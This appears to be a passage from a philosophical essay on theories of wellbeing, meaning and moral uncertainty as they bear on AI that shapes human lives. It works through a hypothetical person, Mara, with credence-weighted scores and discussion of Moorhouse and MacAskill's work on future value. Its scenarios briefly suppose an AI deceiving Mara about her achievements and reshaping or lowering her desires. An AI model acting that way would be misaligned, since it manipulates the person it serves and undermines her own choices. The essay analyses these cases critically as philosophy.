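Other philosophers suspect that "meaning" is another name for part of wellbeing. Philosophy Now's *The Good Life Paradox* presents an argument based on the resemblance between theories of the two. Some theories of meaning appeal to satisfaction and fulfilled desires, as subjective theories of wellbeing do, and others appeal to love, knowledge and achievement, as objective theories do. Wolf's account, which requires both love and a worthy object, looks very much like a hybrid theory. In *Well-Being and Meaning in Life*, Hammerton calls the challenge formidable but thinks a new account of meaning can answer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the psychologist Martin Seligman listed meaning as a part of wellbeing, along with positive emotion, engagement, relationships and accomplishment.

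Woodard (2017), in *What Good is Meaning in Life?*, explains why it is hard to separate meaning from wellbeing. Most philosophers who write about meaning think that it is valuable for its own sake and distinct from every other value. Meaning seems to differ from wellbeing in having a minimum. A life of agony has negative wellbeing, and more agony makes it worse, but nothing could be less meaningful than Sisyphus's original task. But having a minimum also makes meaning unlike other things that are valuable for their own sake, which can apparently get worse without limit.

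Thaddeus Metz avoids the problem by allowing negative meaning, as when someone blows up the Sphinx for fun. Woodard replies that moral or aesthetic value can probably explain what is wrong with this, so the example gives us little reason to recognise a further value. He then considers whether meaning is valuable only for what it brings about. If it is, Mara has lost something because of the lights only if a more meaningful life would have brought her goods that the AI hasn't supplied in another way.

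One way to decide whether meaning is part of wellbeing is to use Stephen Darwall's account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Darwall holds that something is good for a person if we ought to want it for her own sake, in so far as we care about her. Wolf says that we want meaning for the people we care about. If we want it for their sake, and are right to, then on Darwall's account it is part of their wellbeing. But we may want it for other reasons, just as parents want their children to be honest, and not only for the children's sake. Still, if Mara's mother were sorry that her daughter had spent her life looking at coloured lights, she would surely be sorry for Mara, since the lights did nobody else any harm. That is some reason to count meaning as part of wellbeing, although a hedonist will say that the mother's pity is misplaced.

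Adding meaning to Hooker's five goods as a sixth could count the same good twice, because Mara's friendships and boats are already included as friendship and achievement.

Either way, Mara can't easily get meaning by asking for it. Wolf thinks that people who want meaningful lives mustn't focus too much on having them, because meaning comes from caring about things outside oneself. If Mara asked an AI for meaning, it would do better to tell her about something else that needs her attention, such as a neighbour's boat that has come loose from its mooring.

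### Whether we have to choose a theory

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, suggest that we may not need to choose among the theories. They work at universities and at companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and they want AI systems to actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They argue that a comprehensive approach would combine the goods that matter in hedonic, desire-based, objective-list and perfectionist theories. In their example, virtues help people achieve meaningful goals, which brings satisfaction and happiness.

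This description fits the participating life well. Patience helps Mara build a sound boat, she gets the boat she wanted, and she enjoys sailing it. The description also fits much of what people do with AI now, such as taking lessons from a good language tutor.

But a capable AI can break this chain of causes, producing the later links without the earlier ones:

- In the passive life, the AI builds the boats without any patience or skill on Mara's part.
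- In the deceived life, she may be as patient as ever, and she is happy, but there is no boat.
- In the created-desire life, she is satisfied and happy without having a goal worth achieving.
- In the lowered-desire life, she is happy although she wants hardly anything.

The verdicts can also conflict when nothing is wrong with the causes of a person's happiness. Mara's real friends and boats make her happy, but she could be happier if a life of bliss at 10 is open to her.

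Later in the paper, Laukkonen and colleagues accept much of this. They say the dimensions of flourishing "do not reliably align", and that people trade them off differently across cultures and stages of life. Where values are fundamentally opposed, they think designing an AI unavoidably involves choosing between them, and they want people and communities to keep control of that choice. One person might authorise an AI to hold her to her long-term goals, while another might prefer one that just follows instructions.

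This rule about who should decide is sensible, and an objective-list theorist can accept it without believing that people always choose what is best for them. It protects people less in the created-desire and lowered-desire lives, because there the AI has already changed the person who is supposed to choose.

Developers also have to decide what to measure. Laukkonen and colleagues discuss measuring whether an AI helps someone complete a task while building the skills she would need to do it alone. By that standard the AI in the passive life fails, even if Mara only wanted the results and is delighted with them. A survey of contentment would give the same AI a high score, and the AI in the lowered-desire life would do just as well. A company that trained its assistant on only one of these measures would favor some of the theories in the table over others.

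## How much is lost when no theory is certain

A company that trained its AI on the wrong theory of wellbeing would repeat the mistake in every life the AI looked after. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the future could lose most of its value through such a mistake, even if everyone gets most of what they want.

They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time are wonderfully happy, live in peace and can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Such a society could have serious flaws that no one there notices, such as a false theory of wellbeing. Its people might even engineer their own preferences, and their children's, until they were as delighted with mediocre circumstances as Mara is in the lowered-desire life.

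### Happiness machines

Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future full of "happiness machines", blissful beings who have no meaningful autonomy and never grow. On an objective-list theory, this future might lack almost everything of value. They also imagine people filling the future with achievement, understanding, beauty and friendship. If conscious experience is all that matters, those people have wasted resources that could have supported happiness machines.

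The size of each loss depends on further assumptions. With equal weights on Hooker's five goods, a machine in perfect bliss scores 10 out of 50. On Finnis's list, which leaves out pleasure, it might score zero. In the reverse case, Mara's comparison life has feelings at 7 instead of 10, and this 30% loss is serious but is not most of the value.

The loss a hedonist sees is much larger if she also counts beings. If the resources for one rich life could support a thousand happiness machines, each at 10, the rich life yields 7 where 10,000 was possible. This step assumes not only hedonism but also that creating more happy beings makes the world better. It also casts doubt on the first half of the example. An objective-list theorist who counts pleasure and simply adds up goods would find 10,000 in the machines and 37 in the rich life, so she should prefer the machines too. Only someone who thinks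 bliss has little or no value by itself, as strict hybrid theorists do, will still say that the machines lose almost everything.

The loss could also be large if some experiences are much more intense than others. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the best experiences may be far better than ordinary ones, and that other kinds of mind might feel things we can't. They cite a survey in which more than half of respondents called their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If some mind could feel 100 on Mara's scale, her 7 would be 93% short, even with no extra beings. But people's memories of their two most intense experiences are poor evidence of what minds that nobody has built could feel.

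### Multiplying the factors

One bad factor can ruin the whole if the factors multiply. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages ½, so with five of them the expected value is:

½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/32, or about 0.03

We can test how much depends on multiplying by taking the average of the same five factors instead.

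| | Factors multiplied | Factors averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| A future better than 75% of the others | 0.034 | 0.59 |
| A future better than 99.9% of the others | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Share of futures at least half as good as that last one | 1.5% | 69% |

The pessimism comes almost entirely from multiplying the factors. If four factors are at 0.9 and one is at 0.05, their product is about 0.03 and their average is 0.73.

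Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplying with the example of people who have everything except good mental health, or freedom from chronic pain. Such a person's wellbeing may be closer to the median than to that of someone who has it all. The example is true to life, but adding could give the same result, because severe depression is very bad in itself and also spoils friendships and work. Strict hybrid theorists multiply, but other theorists add, and if they add five equally weighted goods, a missing one lowers the total by at most a fifth.

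The expected product also depends on the factors' range and on how they vary together. It would be 0.24 if each factor fell between 0.5 and 1. If the five factors still averaged ½ each but always rose and fell together, it would be 1/6, more than five times the original figure. Moorhouse says in the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a 2025 summary of the essay, that correlation alone can greatly improve the expected value of the future.

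The researcher Carl Shulman raised a deeper objection in the same comments. If value is so fragile, then whatever we fix, many other factors will still be wrong and the future will still be an extreme failure. He argued that far more is at stake in worlds where value isn't fragile, for instance because wiser and richer people tend to get things right, and that the priority there is to prevent a catastrophe that would stop them. MacAskill replied that the answer depends on the number of factors. Perfecting one factor doubles the expected product. With five factors, the gain is 0.03, which is worth having. With a hundred, the doubled product still has about thirty zeros after the decimal point.

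Another commenter proposed multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population size that levels off. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had already suggested a similar view, and that it has other problems. In the commenter's version, for example, bad futures keep getting worse as their populations grow, while the value of good ones levels off, which could make early extinction look attractive. Such a view gives much less reason to favor the thousand machines, but a society with the wrong theory of wellbeing would still get the average wrong.

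The toy model is therefore better as an illustration than as an estimate. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) puts the expected value of a future in which humanity survives at less than 10% of the best feasible one, but that judgment covers many issues besides wellbeing. Such a small percentage can also mislead readers into picturing these futures as barren. Moorhouse warns against this in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, because the joy and freedom in them would be real and might dwarf everything people have enjoyed so far.

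### What philosophers believe

If we can't be certain which theory is true, we need some idea of how likely each one is. About 970 philosophers answered a question on theories of wellbeing in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which also included a question about entering the experience machine.

| Answer | Accepted or leaned towards it | Chose it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Objective list | 53% | 50% |
| Desire satisfaction | 19% | 15% |
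| Hedonism, or another theory based on experience | 13% | 10% |
| Other | 20% | |

The first column adds up to more than 100% because philosophers could choose more than one answer. The form had no hybrid option, but thirteen people wrote one in.

These percentages show how many philosophers chose each theory, not how likely they think it is. If a hundred philosophers all thought an objective-list theory 40% likely and each of the other two 30% likely, all hundred would choose the objective list. The poll would then show 100% support for a theory that none of them thinks more likely than not.

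The answers aren't independent either. Philosophers who think life has an objective meaning also tend to choose the objective list (the correlation is 0.46), so a single underlying outlook may account for many of the votes. Philosophers' answers can also change with the order of the questions. The share in the survey who would divert a runaway trolley changed by about 12 points depending on whether they had already considered pushing a man off a footbridge. That effect was unusually large, but it is still a reason to be cautious about close results.

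Mara's case raises a further problem. As Moorhouse and MacAskill note, a theory of wellbeing becomes popular partly by matching our intuitions about familiar cases, and many theories can match the same few cases while disagreeing about others. Philosophers have learned a good deal about the familiar cases, but a life that an AI controls is very different from them.

Still, the poll is some evidence. It would be odd to be 95% sure of hedonism while knowing that most people who have studied the question reject it, unless one had an argument they had missed.

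### An expected score for Mara

A credence is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. Suppose we have a credence of 0.2 in hedonism, 0.3 in a desire theory, and 0.5 in an objective-list or hybrid theory. We can score Mara's passive life and her participating life under each theory, always giving the participating life 100, and then average the scores, weighted by credence.

| Theory | Credence | Passive life | Comparison life |
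|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 0.2 | 100 | 87.5 |
| Desire theory | 0.3 | 80 | 90 |
| Objective list or hybrid | 0.5 | 30 | 95 |
| Expected score | | 59 | 92 |

For the passive life, the sum is (0.2 × 100) + (0.3 × 80) + (0.5 × 30) = 59.

The hedonist's 87.5 is 7 as a percentage of 8. Each desire score is the percentage of Mara's desires, weighted by strength, that come true. The 80 is based on the assumption that a fifth of her total desire strength is for doing things herself, and the 90 on the assumption that the AI refuses requests that account for a tenth of it. In the last row, 95 is the comparison life's 37 points on the objective list as a percentage of the participating life's 39. The 30 is a rough compromise between the 51 the passive life would get on that list and the 14 it would get on the strictest hybrid.

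If the participating life was the best one open to Mara, her expected loss is 41 points in the passive life and 8 in the comparison life. This lets us talk about lost value without first deciding which theory is true.

The ranking also stays the same under large changes in the credences. If we take the credences from the philosophers who chose exactly one of the three theories, the passive life scores 49 and the comparison life scores 93. The passive life would score higher only if our credence in hedonism were above 78%, with the other two credences kept in the same proportion to each other.

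### Whose points are bigger?

The calculation treats a point on the hedonist's scale as equal to a point on any other theory's, but nothing in the theories themselves supports this.

Within one theory, gambles can give the scores a meaning. Moorhouse and MacAskill call one future twice as good as another if a coin-toss between it and near-term extinction is as good as having the other for certain. A hedonist could compare Mara's lives in the same way, using a life of no value in place of extinction. If the hedonist multiplied all her scores by 15, she would still rank every life and every gamble as before, but the expected scores across theories would change to 339 for the passive life and 337 for the comparison life, reversing their ranking.

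The ranking reverses if differences on the hedonist's scale count more than 14.2 times as much as we assumed. On hedonism the passive life is 12.5 points ahead, which becomes 2.5 when weighted by a credence of 0.2. On the other two theories the comparison life is ahead by 10 and 65 points. Weighted by credences of 0.3 and 0.5, these leads total (0.3 × 10) + (0.5 × 65) = 35.5, and 35.5 ÷ 2.5 = 14.2.

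The obvious way to fix the exchange rate is to give every theory the same range, from 0 for a worthless life to 100 for the best one. Our table does roughly this. In the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, MacAskill calls the same procedure for whole futures "a big mistake" that only looks natural because of the notation. One reason is that the result depends on what is possible. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. If we had set the top of each scale at the best feasible future, that discovery would have cut the weight of theories on which value grows without limit to less than a billionth of what it had been, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think absurd.

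The same problem arises in Mara's case. Suppose her AI discovers how to produce feelings of 80. On the new scale her 8 is worth 10 points and her 7 is worth 8.75, so the hedonist's gap between the two lives shrinks from 12.5 to 1.25. Neither life has changed, and we are as confident in hedonism as before, but hedonism now has a tenth of its former influence on the choice.

Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more plausible to equalise the variance of each theory's scores, so that no theory has higher stakes than another in general, though one may have more at stake in a particular choice. Applied to Mara's six lives, this gives hedonism much more weight. Because hedonism scores five of the six equally, its one difference is large, at 2.7 standard deviations, compared with 1.5 for the gap between the same two lives on the objective list. The comparison life still wins at our credences, but by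 a much smaller margin. Adding a few miserable lives to the six would change the result again. Fitting the scales to the options at hand can also lead to circular choices, so Moorhouse and MacAskill want a method that applies across all decisions. We would still have to decide which possible lives to include in the calculation.

A third approach starts from something two theories agree on. A hedonist and an objective-list theorist might agree about how much one point of pleasure is worth. If so, the hedonist's gap is 1 and the objective-list theorist's is 17, and the comparison life comes out well ahead. But this gives a theory more influence merely for having a longer list. A hedonist could object that pleasure has all the importance that her opponent divides among five goods. One point of pleasure on her theory would then be worth five on his, and the gaps would be 5 and 17.

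For these two lives, all three methods favour the comparison life. The choice of method matters much more for the happiness machines. With pleasure as the common unit, a hedonist who counts beings puts the thousand machines nearly 10,000 units ahead of one rich life. Someone who gives no value to bliss alone puts the rich life ahead by 37. A 1% credence in that kind of hedonism would then be enough to favour the machines. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's own example about bounded and unbounded value, fixing the range strongly favours a safe option, equalising variance makes the two options nearly equal, and looking for agreement favours a risky one.

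We can avoid exchange rates by giving each theory votes in proportion to our credence in it. The comparison life then beats the passive life by 0.8 to 0.2. But votes don't reflect how much is at stake. If one life scored 100 on hedonism and 50 on every other theory, and another scored 10 and 51, the second would win by the same margin, even though it gains only one point on the other theories and loses 90 on hedonism. One remedy is to imagine that the theories have delegates who can trade, so that the hedonist's delegate could concede smaller matters in return for winning this one. But to judge whether a trade is fair, the delegates need some agreement about how much power each starts with, which brings back part of the original problem.

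### Hedging

Another response is to choose an option that does fairly well whichever theory is true. For Mara, this is the participating life, which did well throughout the table of verdicts. Its main drawback is that, on hedonism, she loses a fifth of the possible total if bliss at 10 was open to her.

A society can also split its resources. The scores below are invented, based on the assumptions that value rises in proportion to resources and that bliss alone is worth little on an objective-list or hybrid theory.

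| Use of resources | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective list or hybrid | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on happiness machines | 100 | 20 | 10 | 31 |
| All on rich lives | 5 | 90 | 100 | 78 |
| Half on each | 52.5 | 55 | 55 | 54.5 |

The split guarantees at least half of the best score on every theory, so it would only just count as "mostly great" whichever one is true. But it loses nearly half the value on each theory, and its expected score is well below that of spending everything on rich lives. When value is proportional to resources, a split can never have a higher expected score than the better of its two parts. Someone who chooses this split accepts a lower expected score to avoid the worst case.

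Splitting the resources looks much better if returns diminish. Suppose half the resources secure nine tenths of what rich lives can offer. The split then scores at least 81 on the desire theory and 90 on the objective-list or hybrid theory. Its expected score rises to about 80, slightly above the 78 for spending everything on rich lives.

It also matters whether each side sees the other's half as wasted or as bad. A list theorist who thinks happiness machines are merely pointless can accept sharing the future with them, but one who thinks it is wrong to create beings without autonomy may not accept them at any ratio. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an extreme example for views that cap the value of good things and count bad things separately. If the good in a single star system is enough to reach half the cap, then one star system's worth of bad things among 10²² can be enough to stop the whole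 future from being mostly great.

A reader in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* asked whether we should aim for the best future, which we will probably miss, or just keep improving the one we have. He cited the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who pointed out that the nearest improvement sometimes takes us away from the ideal. Moorhouse replied that he hopes the two aims usually recommend similar things, such as preventing anyone from gaining too much power. The two aims may well conflict for wellbeing, since friends and effort can crowd out bliss, and vice versa.

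Delaying the choice is a hedge that sacrifices less than splitting does. MacAskill thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures look like, and proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state in which many moral views can flourish, many futures remain open, and people make the major decisions after careful reflection. Mara could do something similar by starting with the participating life and leaving the decision about bliss until she is thirty. According to hedonism, ten years at 8 instead of 10 would lose her 20 points out of 600. Starting with bliss would be a worse hedge, because after ten years she might not want to reconsider.
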